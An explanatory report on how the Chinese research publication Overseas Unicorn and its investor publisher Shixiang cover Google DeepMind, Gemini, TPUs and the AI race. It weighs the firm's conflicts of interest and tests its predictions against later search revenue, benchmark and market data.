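# How Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) covers Google DeepMind, Gemini and Google's AI strategy

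## What is Overseas Unicorn, and how does it write about Google?

Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) is a Chinese-language research publication about technology companies outside China, especially those that build AI. Its publisher, Shixiang (拾象), is a Beijing investment firm that buys stakes in companies in the same field. Overseas Unicorn publishes its articles mainly on the messaging service WeChat and has released a podcast irregularly since March 2023. It covers Google as the owner of a search engine that new AI products might displace, a rival to OpenAI in building models, a backer of other AI companies, and the parent of the Google DeepMind laboratory.

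### Who writes it, and for whom

Li Guangmi (李广密) founded Shixiang in late 2019 after several years at the venture firm Sequoia China, according to *Shixiang Capital*, F4 Fund's September 2026 investor profile. Li speaks for the firm in most of its conversations about the AI race. A Shixiang co-founder who appears on the podcast as Penny started Overseas Unicorn. Three colleagues joined Penny on the podcast in April 2026: Siqi, who runs content for the firm and the publication; Cage, who leads AI research and follows private companies; and Feihong, who covers listed software and hardware companies.

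Overseas Unicorn has no newsroom separate from the investors at Shixiang. According to F4 Fund, Shixiang has 11 to 50 people and bases its investments on this same research. Its clients are Chinese technology entrepreneurs and internet companies that want to own foreign technology shares.

The free articles are meant for a wider readership. 海外独角兽 calls itself an "open-source" research platform, meaning it gives its research away, and says it aims to close an information gap between China and the rest of the world's technology industry. Some of the podcast notes end with glossaries that explain both basic terms, such as hallucination (an AI model stating something false), and fairly technical ones about training on many chips at once. The podcast therefore seems intended for people who work in or invest in technology but don't necessarily build models.

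In the text that introduced the podcast (undated, but from around March 2023), Overseas Unicorn said it had published nearly 200 long research pieces over the previous three years, with analyses of more than 150 leading private companies. F4 Fund still gave the total as "nearly 200" in September 2026, but it almost certainly copied the old number, and the real total is surely higher by now.

Overseas Unicorn takes its name from its company studies, a "unicorn" being a private start-up worth over a billion dollars. A typical study covers one firm, such as the chatbot maker Character.AI or the image generator Midjourney, and argues for a view of its product and market. The publication also runs many interviews with researchers and founders, some in a series called "Best Minds". Other pieces, with titles like "Perplexity CEO: AI start-ups should build the product first and the model later",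 look like translations or digests of talks given elsewhere, though it isn't possible to tell from a title alone who asked the questions.

Closed-door discussions are another source. Overseas Unicorn held a three-hour discussion on 19 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and an edited recording became the first podcast episode. Shixiang also issues predictions once a year, most recently a list of twenty for 2026. Li reviews the AI race in quarterly conversations with Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), a business journalist at Tencent News who used to write for the magazine *Caijing*. Both of their podcasts carried at least four of these conversations between January and September 2024.

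### Google DeepMind, Gemini and the TPU

Three parts of Google's AI business recur in this coverage. Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, an internal team. The two had worked separately and at times competed. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, ran the merged laboratory until August 2026. DoNews' *Gemini*, a page of Chinese technology headlines, reports that Hassabis then became chairman and chief scientist, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini.

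Gemini is the laboratory's family of AI models. Google announced it on 6 December 2023 as the successor to the language models LaMDA and PaLM 2, according to Wikipedia's *Gemini (language model)*. The models are multimodal, meaning they handle images, sound and video as well as text. Google's chatbot is also called Gemini, but it started out in 2023 as Bard, the name used in the older Overseas Unicorn titles. The current generation of models is Gemini 4. Google released four versions of it (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *7周连发4款新模型，全网排队给“北美大豆包”道歉*.

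A TPU, or Tensor Processing Unit, is a chip that Google designs for training and running AI models. Most of the industry buys general-purpose AI chips from Nvidia. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Unit* lists Gemini, Search, Photos and Maps among the products that run on TPUs. For years, outside companies could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud service. By November 2025, Google was also selling the physical chips to several firms, according to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) in the chip-research newsletter SemiAnalysis. These sales turned TPUs from an internal cost advantage into a possible separate business, which investors have to value differently.

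### The pieces about Google

The podcast feed is the best public index to this coverage. It has 14 episodes, the latest from 17 April 2026, and the staff link to a few related articles under many of them. The table lists the entries in which Google is a main subject, then those in which it has a smaller but definite part. The feed doesn't give dates for linked articles, so "by" marks the date of the earliest episode that links to each one.

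| Date | Chinese title | English translation | Kind | Google's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 January 2024 | 专访 VideoPoet 作者：LLM 能带来真正的视觉智能 | Interview with a VideoPoet author: language models can bring real visual intelligence | Interview | Main subject |
| 12 June 2025 | LLM 竞赛 2025: 超越 Google 之路 | The 2025 language-model race: the road to surpassing Google | Podcast discussion | Main subject |
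| By 19 July 2025 | Isomorphic Labs：DeepMind 创始人再创业，打造制药界的 TSMC | Isomorphic Labs: DeepMind's founder starts again, to build the TSMC of drug-making | Company study | Main subject |
| By 30 March 2023 | Anthropic：出走 OpenAI，Google 站队，AGI 是天使还是魔鬼？ | Anthropic: out of OpenAI, Google picks a side; is AGI an angel or a devil? | Company study | Investor |
| By 5 January 2024 | Perplexity AI，比Google Bard和Bing Chat更靠谱的问答引擎 | Perplexity AI, a more reliable answer engine than Google Bard and Bing Chat | Company study | Rival |
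| 5 January 2024 | 新摩尔定律时代：拾象 2024 LLM 猜想 | The age of a new Moore's law: Shixiang's 2024 language-model conjectures | Quarterly conversation | One of three established contenders |
| 24 April 2024 | AGI 马拉松与大基建，2024 年全球大模型会如何演进？ | The AGI marathon and the great build-out: how will large models develop in 2024? | Quarterly conversation | Publisher of open models |
| 24 June 2024 | 为什么 AGI 应用还没有大爆发？ | Why have AGI applications not taken off yet? | Quarterly conversation | Rival to Perplexity |

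(AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

VideoPoet is a Google language model that generates video. The interview's headline states the VideoPoet author's thesis that the technique behind chatbots can also produce an understanding of the visual world. Isomorphic Labs is the drug-discovery company that Hassabis founded under Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2021. The comparison with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips other firms design, suggests that Overseas Unicorn saw Isomorphic Labs as a future supplier to the whole drug industry.

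Google is seldom the main subject of these entries. In most of them, it appears as a start-up's competitor or investor. No title in the feed contains the word Gemini or TPU, and the notes to the April 2026 episode, a review of the previous quarter in Silicon Valley, mention OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia but not Google. One shouldn't read too much into this. The feed links to only a few dozen articles, while the publication had produced nearly 200 by early 2023, and a publication with "unicorn" in its name will naturally write more about start-ups than about a company that went public in 2004.

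The record is much more detailed for some pieces than for others. It has only titles and WeChat links for the VideoPoet interview and the Isomorphic study. For the 2024 conversations, it has long lists of timestamped topics, which show the questions and sometimes the answers. The discussion about surpassing Google matters most here, but its entry is only a one-sentence summary in English. The summary presents coding tools and agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps) as the way to get past Google's hold on the distribution of information.

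Its date is also uncertain. Four episodes are dated 12 June 2025, which looks like a batch upload, and the conversation may well be some months older. This matters for a publication that makes forecasts, because a few months can determine whether a prediction came before or after the event.

### Whose opinion is it?

The company studies and annual predictions are Shixiang's own analysis, and the firm is responsible for them. The quarterly conversations are close to being its own analysis too. Zhang mostly represents the other podcast, and Overseas Unicorn described the January 2024 conversation as a condensed summary of its continuing research, so it is fair to treat Li's answers there as the firm's view.

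Interviews and closed-door sessions are different. Overseas Unicorn stated in a disclaimer that the audio of the March 2023 session represents only the guests' views. There were more than a dozen guests, including Li Guangmi, the researcher Fu Yao, partners from several venture funds, and Li Zhifei, who heads the Chinese AI company Mobvoi.

Readers who confuse the two kinds can see a change of mind that never happened. One chapter of the March 2023 recording has a heading to the effect that open source may be a false proposition in the era of large models. (An open model is one that anybody can download and run.) Thirteen months later, Li and Zhang discussed why open models would destroy the commercial value of closed models, now that Google and Elon Musk had both started to release open ones. This would be a reversal if both opinions came from the same person, but the first came from one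 of many participants in the recording, and Li may never have held it.

Overseas Unicorn's staff write the introductions to its interviews, and these can be careless about Google. In July 2025 the publication interviewed Qiao Zhuoran, a scientist at the start-up Chai Discovery, about a model that designs antibodies. The introduction credits AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of molecules, with a Nobel Prize. The 2024 chemistry prize went to people, including Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, whose share recognised their work on the earlier AlphaFold 2. The rest of the introduction is typical of the coverage. It praises AlphaFold as a milestone, describes structure prediction as only the start of drug research, and then presents Chai as the company that reproduced AlphaFold's approach fastest.

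### What Shixiang owns

Shixiang makes money if some of the companies it writes about do well. F4 Fund says Shixiang holds stakes in ByteDance, SpaceX, Epic Games and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It also says Shixiang has put more than $1 billion into over 20 private technology companies and has $1.5 billion under management. Detailed news reports support only the DeepSeek stake. The other three are plausible for a firm of this kind, but the evidence for them is F4 Fund's summary of unnamed public reporting. F4 Fund leaves Anthropic off the list because Li has discussed it as part of a model portfolio without confirming that Shixiang owns a stake.

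DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026. *DeepSeek或已敲定500亿元首轮融资；星海图联合凯辉基金发起创业伙伴计划* (可, 2026) reports a round of about RMB 50 billion, including roughly 20 billion from the founder, Liang Wenfeng, 10 billion from Tencent and 1.5 billion (about $210 million) from Shixiang. These figures come from a single newspaper, the *STAR Market Daily*, which got them from several investment firms. 澎湃新闻's *融资消息曝光后DeepSeek上线识图模式，但认不出梁文锋* (2026) gives the same list and adds that a person inside DeepSeek told the reporter the account was broadly true.

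DeepSeek requires its investors to hold their shares for five years, according to 邹 and 刘 (2026) in *虚构的百亿份额*, so Shixiang would have to keep its stake until the middle of 2031. The investment has already gained value on paper. A second round valued DeepSeek at RMB 615.5 billion in October, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, up from a little over 330 billion in June. The new money accounts for only part of the increase.

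Shixiang's stake in DeepSeek has given it a reason, since June 2026, to want cheap Chinese models to take business from Google, because DeepSeek's models compete with Gemini. Anything it has published since then calls for caution. The stake does not explain its earlier judgements, because every episode in the podcast feed predates it.

Shixiang also has a small opposing interest. In June 2024 it launched AGIX, an index of listed companies that it hoped would become the Nasdaq 100 of the AI era. Its researchers screened more than a thousand companies and chose about 50 in hardware, infrastructure and applications. Overseas Unicorn advertised the index in the notes to two of its quarterly conversations that year, directly below the discussion of the companies involved.

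Shixiang gave the index's ticker as SOLEAGIX, which the German index provider Solactive uses for its Solactive Etna Artificial General Intelligence Index. The American fund manager KraneShares then launched an exchange-traded fund, also called AGIX, to track it. The fund's sub-adviser is Etna Capital Management. KraneShares' *AGIX FAQ* describes Etna's founders only as AI engineers and investors. It is unclear how Etna and Shixiang are related, and whether Shixiang earns a fee from the fund.

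In early December 2026, Alphabet's class A shares made up 3.79% of the fund's net assets, about $14.4 million, making Alphabet the third-largest holding after Anthropic and Meta, according to KraneShares' published holdings. At the end of May the figure was 3.71%, according to Trackinsight's *KraneShares Public-Private AI & Technology ETF*. Alphabet's weight in the index is probably somewhat higher, because the fund also keeps part of its money in private companies outside the index. But Alphabet is one of more than fifty holdings, and the money in the fund belongs to its shareholders. Compared with RMB 1.5 billion of DeepSeek stock, this holding gives Shixiang very little reason to flatter Google.

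## Did Overseas Unicorn expect AI products to replace Google Search?

Overseas Unicorn broadly expected AI products to replace Google Search, though it rarely meant that someone would build a better search engine. Google earns most of its money by charging businesses to appear where people look for things. Overseas Unicorn's coverage of this question began in 2023 with a start-up that answered questions more reliably than Google's chatbot. By 2025 it was discussing how a chatbot or an agent could replace Google as the place where people start looking. In April 2026 its staff argued that having the most users, which a company gains by being that starting place, no longer guaranteed having the most value.

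### Perplexity

Perplexity, a San Francisco start-up, runs a product that searches the web and writes answers with links to its sources. In an April article, Fortune (2023) counted ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard among Perplexity's competitors. The start-up's founders included researchers who had worked at Meta, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, was one of its backers. The company had just begun to let users choose which kinds of sources they wanted.

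The headline of an Overseas Unicorn article called Perplexity a more reliable "answer engine" than Bard or Bing Chat. The article almost certainly dates from 2023, since Bard opened to the public that March and Microsoft renamed Bing Chat in November. The headline compares Perplexity with Google's chatbot, not with Google Search. Bard's reliability was easy to criticize at the time because Google's first advertisement for it, in February 2023, contained a mistake about the James Webb telescope. A product could be more reliable than Bard and still take almost no traffic from Search, which many people use only to find a shop, a login page or tomorrow's weather. The headline is decent evidence that Overseas Unicorn thought AI answers were becoming good enough to rely on, but weak evidence that it expected AI products to replace Search.

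Li Guangmi and Zhang Xiaojun discussed Perplexity again in June 2024. By then they regarded it as the only AI application to have broken out in the past year, according to the topic list that 海外独角兽 published with the episode. They asked what would stop Google and OpenAI from copying its product and taking its customers, and whether it would grow as an independent company or be sold.

A more general claim near the end of the conversation is that start-ups depend on big companies and do not disrupt them. That is a cautious position for a firm that invests in start-ups. The claim fits Perplexity well, because a company that relies on other firms' models can lose its advantage when those firms launch the same product. Li and Zhang also thought that neither models nor products were good enough yet, and expected new kinds of AI product to take off about six months after GPT-5. They thought GPT-5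 might appear at the end of 2024, but OpenAI released it in August 2025.

The worry about the moat has held up. 国信证券 (2026), the Chinese broker Guosen Securities, reported in March 2026 that user numbers at Perplexity and the coding tool Cursor had started to suffer because neither company had a strong model of its own. This weakens the case for the Perplexity chief executive's advice to build the product first and the model later. A start-up that follows the advice can still do well for its investors without ever becoming independent of the large companies. SpaceX later bought Cursor, according to the news digest *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*.

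### The "next Google"

*LLM 竞赛 2025: 超越 Google 之路* ("the road to surpassing Google") treats Google as the company to beat. The episode is very probably the fifth quarterly conversation, because it follows the fourth, from September 2024, in the feed, although the summary credits only "industry experts". That puts the recording between September 2024 and June 2025. Li and Zhang recorded their outlook for 2024 as a New Year special, and the title here also suggests an outlook for the coming year, so the best guess is that they recorded it around New Year 2025. If that is right, they were talking before Google launched AI Mode, the version of Search that works like a chatbot, in the spring of 2025.

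Li reportedly said that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Doubao and others were competing to be the "next Google". Doubao is a chatbot made by ByteDance, in which Shixiang reportedly holds a stake. These products look very different from a search engine and from one another, so the phrase only makes sense if "Google" means a position in the market.

The feed's summary mentions coding and agents but not the reasoning. The 2024 conversations contain part of that reasoning, and the account below is a probable reconstruction of the rest.

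A search engine gives users a list of pages to read, while a chatbot reads the pages and gives them an answer. Once people are in the habit of asking ChatGPT first, Google can't show them ads, however good its own results are. Any company with a capable model can try to create this habit, which would explain why Li's list of contenders was so long.

But Google can write answers too, and it already has the users. A challenger that only answers questions is therefore in Perplexity's position, with a product that Google can copy. Agents offer a way out because they take over the work that comes after the answer. In April 2024 Li and Zhang had already suggested that the AGI era might not need a killer app, only an agent available anywhere and at any time. Such an agent would compare options, make bookings and pay, as well as look things up.

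Coding tools make more sense as a way to overtake a search company once agents are involved, because agents use software to get things done. An agent that can write and run code can work through a website's data or make a small tool for a single job, without waiting for a developer to release an app. The summary mentions Google's dominance in both information distribution and "application development", and coding agents directly threaten the latter.

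AI agents could also divert money that advertisers now pay Google. Suppose a hotel pays Google $2 for each click on its advertisement, and one click in 25 leads to a booking, so each booking costs the hotel $50 in advertising. If a traveller instead asks an agent for a quiet room under $200, the agent reads the prices and books one without clicking on any advertisements or being influenced by a slogan. The hotel would still pay up to $50 for the guest, but the money would go to whoever decides which hotels the agent considers.

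Li has since reportedly made the broader claim that agents will hurt platforms that depend on traffic, meaning those that attract visitors and sell their attention. The hotel example shows why, but the $50 could still become a commission, part of a subscription or payment for a place inside the answer. Overseas Unicorn was aware of the last possibility, since by July 2025 it had published a study of OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, which it presented as the first in medicine to be funded by advertising. A product that replaces Google Search might therefore have much the same business model.

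All this assumes that a company other than Google will own the agent, and that assumption is weak. An agent needs permission to read a person's email, open their browser and use their payment details, and Google already makes Android, Chrome and Gmail. *AI Gateways & OS*, an unsigned and fairly weak source, therefore argues that the owners of operating systems and browsers are more likely than OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity to control the agent layer first. The argument seems right, at least for me-too products, because a challenger's agent would have to be so much better than Google's that people would bother to give it access.

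### From users to tasks

By the April 2026 episode, the discussion had moved on from whether AI products would replace Google Search. Four of Li's colleagues said that AI companies were now competing for the top 1% of chatbot users, who bring them "high-value tasks" in knowledge work, rather than for chatbot users in general. They described the formula for value as moving from daily active users × average advertising revenue per user towards token consumption × price per task.

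In the old formula, an advertising business's revenue is DAU, the number of people who use the product each day, multiplied by ARPU, the average revenue from each of them. With a billion users and $50 a year from each, a company takes in $50 billion. To earn the same from the top 1% of those users, it would need $5,000 a year from each of ten million people, or a little over $400 a month. Hardly anyone would pay that for a search engine, but an employer might well pay it for an agent that does a good part of an analyst's job.

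The new formula doesn't work as literal arithmetic, because tokens multiplied by dollars per task do not give dollars. It needs one more quantity, the number of tokens that a task takes:

revenue = (tokens used ÷ tokens per task) × price per task

A model that uses a billion tokens at 50,000 per task completes 20,000 tasks, which bring in $40,000 at $2 each. A better model that needs only 25,000 tokens per task brings in the same revenue with half the tokens. So heavy token use is a sign of value only if somebody is paying for the result.

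The four colleagues compared this with a pool of white-collar wages that they put at $40 trillion. That estimate looks high, since world output is around $115 trillion a year and labour of every kind receives a little more than half of it. But the comparison holds even if the estimate is far too high, because 1% of their pool would be $400 billion, well above what Google earns from search advertising in a year. This argument differs from the one about the "next Google", because a company could become bigger than Google by selling work to employers, without taking any of Google's search business.

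They also predicted that cheap models would supply 80% of tokens while 80% of AI spending went to the top models. They did not spell out what this implies for prices, but it is easy to work out. Take 100 million tokens that cost $100 in total:

| | Tokens | Spending | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models | 80 million | $20 | $0.25 |
| Top models | 20 million | $80 | $4.00 |

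The average token from a top model costs 16 times as much. This ratio is very sensitive to the split, falling to about 5 at 70/70 and rising to 81 at 90/90, so the prediction is better read as a large premium for the best model than as a forecast of a particular price. The ratio also doesn't measure profit, because the best models usually cost more to run. The colleagues explained the premium by saying that people would be afraid of missing out if they hadn't hired the best agent.

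It is hard to apply any of this to Google. Its chief executive does treat tokens as a measure of adoption: Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, gave the volume across Google's products two years earlier as 9.7 trillion a month. By July 2025 Google had reported 980 trillion, about a hundred times as much. But most of those tokens went into Google's own products, and nobody buys the tokens behind a free summary at the top of a search page. Google pays for them and earns the money back, if at all, by the old formula of keeping people on a page with advertisements. An 80/20 split of AI spending doesn't count them, so Google could have a small share of that spending and still make a great deal of money from AI.

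### Google Search in 2025 and 2026

If AI products were taking Google's position in the way that Li described, its search advertising should eventually suffer. In 2025 it grew faster as the year went on, according to Alphabet's quarterly results:

| 2025 | Revenue from "Google Search & other" | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $50.7 billion | 10% |
| Second quarter | $54.2 billion | 12% |
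| Third quarter | $56.6 billion | 15% |
| Fourth quarter | $63.1 billion | 17% |

The total was about $225 billion, up from $198 billion in 2024. It includes advertising in Gmail, Maps and the Play store, but Search is by far the largest part. Anyone who heard the early-2025 episode about surpassing Google and expected trouble within the year was wrong.

It is less clear how much this counts against the longer-term argument. Google makes its search money from the minority of queries made by people who are about to spend money, so it loses no revenue when someone asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis instead. Revenue can also grow while people search less, if advertisers pay more for each click. People could use Google less and less for years before they stopped using it to look for hotels and insurance, and total revenue would not show the change until then.

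The user numbers have a similar problem. AI Overviews, the written summaries above the search results, had more than 2 billion monthly users by July 2025, but Google shows them automatically, so the number mainly reflects how many people use Search. AI Mode, which had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, is better evidence because people have to choose it. The Gemini chatbot grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to about 750 million in a March 2026 comparison by 国信证券. Google clearly got people to use its own AI answers, but these figures don't show whether those people would otherwise have used ordinary Search, which earns money more reliably, or ChatGPT, whose market share fell below 50% in 2026 as Google's rose.

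*AI Gateways & OS* quotes an estimate from StatCounter, a web-traffic firm, that Google had 90.02% of the world's search market in April 2026. That figure doesn't show whether AI products are replacing Google Search, because StatCounter counts the visits that search engines send to websites. Questions that people ask ChatGPT instead of a search engine are left out of the total, so Google could keep its 90% share even if people use search engines less.

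Google has acted as if the threat were real. In May 2026 it rebuilt its search box so that a short query can expand into a long chatbot-style conversation. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) called this a balancing act, in which Google disrupts its own products while protecting businesses that earn tens of billions in profit.

Google's new ad formats are a fairly direct response to the claim about agents and traffic. Someone who searches for an espresso machine may now see an ad in which Gemini picks a matching product and writes a description for that shopper, according to a May 2026 post on Google's Chinese-language blog. Another format puts a company's own agent inside the ad, so a student comparing colleges can ask it questions instead of filling in a form. Since January 2026, Google has also been testing "Direct Offers", which show customers a discount while they are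 still comparing products, with brands such as Gap and L'Oréal. It has announced plans to build a checkout into these offers.

In the hotel example, this is Google trying to collect the $50 itself. It may work as long as a person still reads the page and can be tempted by an offer. Li's argument concerns people who hand over the whole purchase and never see the page, which was not yet common enough in 2025 for that year's revenue figures to test the argument.

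## Did Overseas Unicorn expect Google to overtake OpenAI?

Overseas Unicorn does not seem to have predicted that Google would overtake OpenAI. In the 2024 conversations, Li Guangmi considered Google one of three established contenders but looked to OpenAI and Anthropic for the next advance. Li later reportedly said that the OpenAI and Google camps take turns leading. That fairly describes how their models compared in 2025 and 2026, but the comparison is quite different for users, revenue and chips.

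### The rankings, by date

In January 2024, a month after Google announced Gemini, Li and Zhang Xiaojun took it for granted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the model race, and spent about sixteen minutes, by 海外独角兽's published timestamps, on who else could join. They also expected 2024 to be decisive in the contest among Silicon Valley's model companies, but the lead changed several times in the next two years. Their choice of contenders has held up much better. In November 2026, reviewers were still comparing Google's newest model with one each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

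OpenAI is the obvious candidate to be hurt most by open models from Google and others, though the notes to the April 2024 conversation don't name a company. OpenAI sells access to its models, while Google can give a model away and make its money from advertising. Google could therefore hurt OpenAI without building a better model. In April 2026, Shixiang's staff took nearly the opposite view. They expected most AI spending to go to the top models, almost all of which are closed.

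In the September 2024 conversation, Li and Zhang argued that self-play reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising against itself, would drive the next stage of progress. DeepMind had made this method famous with its Go-playing programs, but Google does not appear in the notes to the conversation. Overseas Unicorn instead named OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as the models that would show whether the method was working. This is the best evidence from 2024 that Shixiang ranked Google third, although notes written on the day OpenAI released o1 would naturally focus on OpenAI.

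The episode on surpassing Google, probably from around New Year 2025, was about Google's hold on the distribution of information, so it doesn't show that Li thought Google had the best model.

In August 2025 Shixiang published a quarterly essay that included a model portfolio for investing in AGI worldwide. Any weight it gave Google, compared with those for OpenAI and Anthropic, would be the most precise statement of the firm's view. F4 Fund mentions that the portfolio included Anthropic but gives no weights. Shixiang's AGIX index can't be used for the comparison because it launched as an index of listed companies and OpenAI was private. The essay also discussed how the laboratories' plans were diverging. If they were no longer pursuing the same goals, a single ranking would be less useful to investors than it had been in 2024.

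At the end of 2025, Shixiang published *拾象 2026 AI Best Ideas：20 大关键预测* ("20 key predictions"). The April 2026 podcast notes quote only one of these predictions, that "we may be the last generation of white-collar workers", and add that it already looked more like a fact than a forecast. That prediction does not directly address Google's competitive position.

The date of Li's remark about taking turns is uncertain. The conversation doesn't appear to be in Overseas Unicorn's feed, which has no episodes between September 2025 and April 2026. The remark makes most sense if Li made it after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, since few people thought Google was ahead before then. Li was in effect predicting that neither side would keep a lead for long.

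An investor who speaks of a "camp" probably means a company and its suppliers, partners and customers. Google's camp might then include Anthropic, which Google partly owns and supplies with chips. Overseas Unicorn had known about that relationship since its 2023 study of Anthropic.

Overseas Unicorn's podcast notes contain no judgement on the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain, or on the pace and quality of the Gemini releases.

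### Gemini against its rivals

Google took the lead in model quality in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro entered Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in first place with a score of 154. Epoch AI is a research institute, and its index combines many benchmarks into one score. Fortune (2025) noted that analysts had been calling Google a laggard for three years, but that the new model and a chip deal with Anthropic had reassured investors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned staff that the company's lead was shrinking. In early December, according to DoNews, OpenAI declared a "code red" and postponed its advertising plans to concentrate on ChatGPT.

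Google's lead was brief. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had soon regained first place on some important coding and agent tests, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had then made further gains in reasoning.

A model's lead on an index can also be smaller than the uncertainty in its score. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, a score of about 149, with a plausible range from 146 to 155. The top score had been rising by roughly 15.5 points a year, so this nine-point range equals about seven months of progress. If the ranges for the best models are similar, the index can't reliably separate two rivals that are a few points apart.

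By the end of April 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) was describing an industry whose leader changed every few months. Google fell behind that summer. Two core Gemini researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, left for Anthropic, as did John Jumper, while Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI. On 23 July 钛媒体's *Gemini跌出全球前十，谷歌的AI帝国出路在哪儿？* reported in its headline that Gemini had dropped out of the world's top ten. Such a ranking depends heavily on the leaderboard, and versions of one rival's model can take up several places, but it was clearly a steep fall from first.

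Two weeks later, Google moved Demis Hassabis out of daily management at Google DeepMind, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers to found a company called Discovery Loop. DoNews reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was unhappy about trailing Anthropic and pressed the Gemini team to move faster.

SemiAnalysis concluded that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. It blamed departures from the reinforcement learning teams and a poor allocation of computing power, and wrote of Google's models that "their odds of reaching SOTA again have dropped to zero". (SOTA, "state of the art", means the best result anyone has achieved.)

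Later events went against that forecast. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 28 October, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. On the general intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, Neon scored 61, against 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to 凤凰网's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026). On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete office work across several programs, Neon scored 56.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol 41.3%.

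These results don't quite put Google ahead of OpenAI, because OpenAI's strongest model was GPT-6.2 Astra, not Sol. Neon also scored 61 only at its highest reasoning setting, and 60 at the next one down. Opus 5.5 stayed slightly ahead of Neon on two coding tests, by 65.8% to 65.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and by 47.3% to 46.2% on FrontierCode 2.0. But Neon narrowly beat Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger Anthropic model than Opus 5.5, on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Results this close show that Google still has a chance of returning to the front.

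The pace of the releases is less impressive than it looks. Google developed Carbon from Argon, then adapted both Hydrogen and Neon from Carbon, so it did not build four models from scratch in 49 days. Neon mainly made Carbon's abilities cheaper to use, completing the same evaluation tasks for 32% less on average at the default setting. The first Gemini 4 model came more than ten months after Gemini 3, with only intermediate versions in between.

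Li's remark fits this history as a claim about whether any company could hold the lead for long. It fits less well as a claim about a contest between two companies, because Anthropic did much of the overtaking. Counting Anthropic as part of Google's camp solves that problem, but then we can infer little about Gemini from the remark, because Google's camp could lead while Google's own model was far behind.

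### Users and revenue

OpenAI was well ahead in users when Gemini 3 came out. Wrede (2025) reported in *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top* that ChatGPT was the world's most popular AI app by monthly users in October 2025 and Gemini was fifth, with three Chinese models between them. A ranking of apps probably misses many people who use Gemini on the web or through other Google products, so the gap may have been smaller.

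The gap then narrowed as Gemini gained users and ChatGPT's market share fell. DoNews reported in April that OpenAI had also missed its own targets for user growth and revenue. None of this shows that Google overtook OpenAI, since a company can lose market share and still have the most users.

The comparison may soon become harder to make. Apple agreed in January 2026 to build its Apple Intelligence features, including a new Siri, on Gemini. People who ask Siri a question may then be using Google's model without opening the Gemini app. A count of Gemini app users would not include them, even though OpenAI would have lost possible customers.

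Alphabet has always had far more revenue than OpenAI, so "overtaking" only makes sense as a comparison of AI revenue, which Alphabet doesn't report separately. The closest figure is Google Cloud's revenue, which comes from renting out computing power and selling access to Gemini, but also from selling a lot of ordinary storage and software.

Google Cloud took in $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 34% on a year earlier, but was still third in the cloud industry, according to 财富中文网 (2025). Microsoft and Amazon each had more than twice as much cloud revenue. An analyst at Counterpoint Research also placed Google behind Microsoft and Anthropic in getting businesses to adopt AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was $24.8 billion, up 82% on a year earlier.

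Gemini's trouble that summer therefore came during a boom for Google Cloud. SemiAnalysis believes Google Cloud gained more from the upheaval at DeepMind than either OpenAI or Anthropic did. This is probably because Gemini's researchers and Google's cloud customers want the same scarce chips, so when Google gives fewer to DeepMind, it has more to rent to other labs.

Alphabet's profit is an even worse guide to how well Gemini is doing. Net profit for the second quarter of 2026 was $112.1 billion, but that included $99 billion in investment gains, much of it probably from stakes in companies such as Anthropic. Google can profit from the success of a lab that is beating its own, so Alphabet's shares are a poor way to bet on Gemini alone.

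### The cost argument for TPUs

Overseas Unicorn's podcast notes contain two premises of the usual argument for TPUs, though no judgement on TPUs themselves. In January 2024 Li and Zhang discussed why the next generation of models would cost more to train even as the cost of AI chips fell. In April they named computing power and data centre construction as the main bottleneck to AGI. If both are true, a company that gets its computing power more cheaply than its rivals has an advantage that grows with every generation.

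Google's advantage comes from the margin on the chips. Nvidia keeps roughly three quarters of its revenue as gross profit, and a laboratory that buys Nvidia chips pays for that. Google designs its own chips and pays only the firms that help it design and make them. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on a cluster of Nvidia chips, of which $60 million goes on the chips and the rest on buildings, power and networking. The comparison below assumes that TPUs do the same work, cost the same to make and carry a much smaller supplier's margin:

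| Cost | Nvidia cluster | TPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips | $15 million | $15 million |
| Suppliers' margin on the chips | $45 million | $15 million |
| Buildings, power and networking | $40 million | $40 million |
| Total | $100 million | $70 million |

Google would pay 30% less for the same computing power or, with the full $100 million, get about 43% more of it. It could use the difference to train a larger model, charge less for each token or give away more answers in Search. On a $10 billion budget, it would save $3 billion. Google also has to pay its own chip designers however many chips it makes, so designing chips saves money only for a company that needs a very large number of them.

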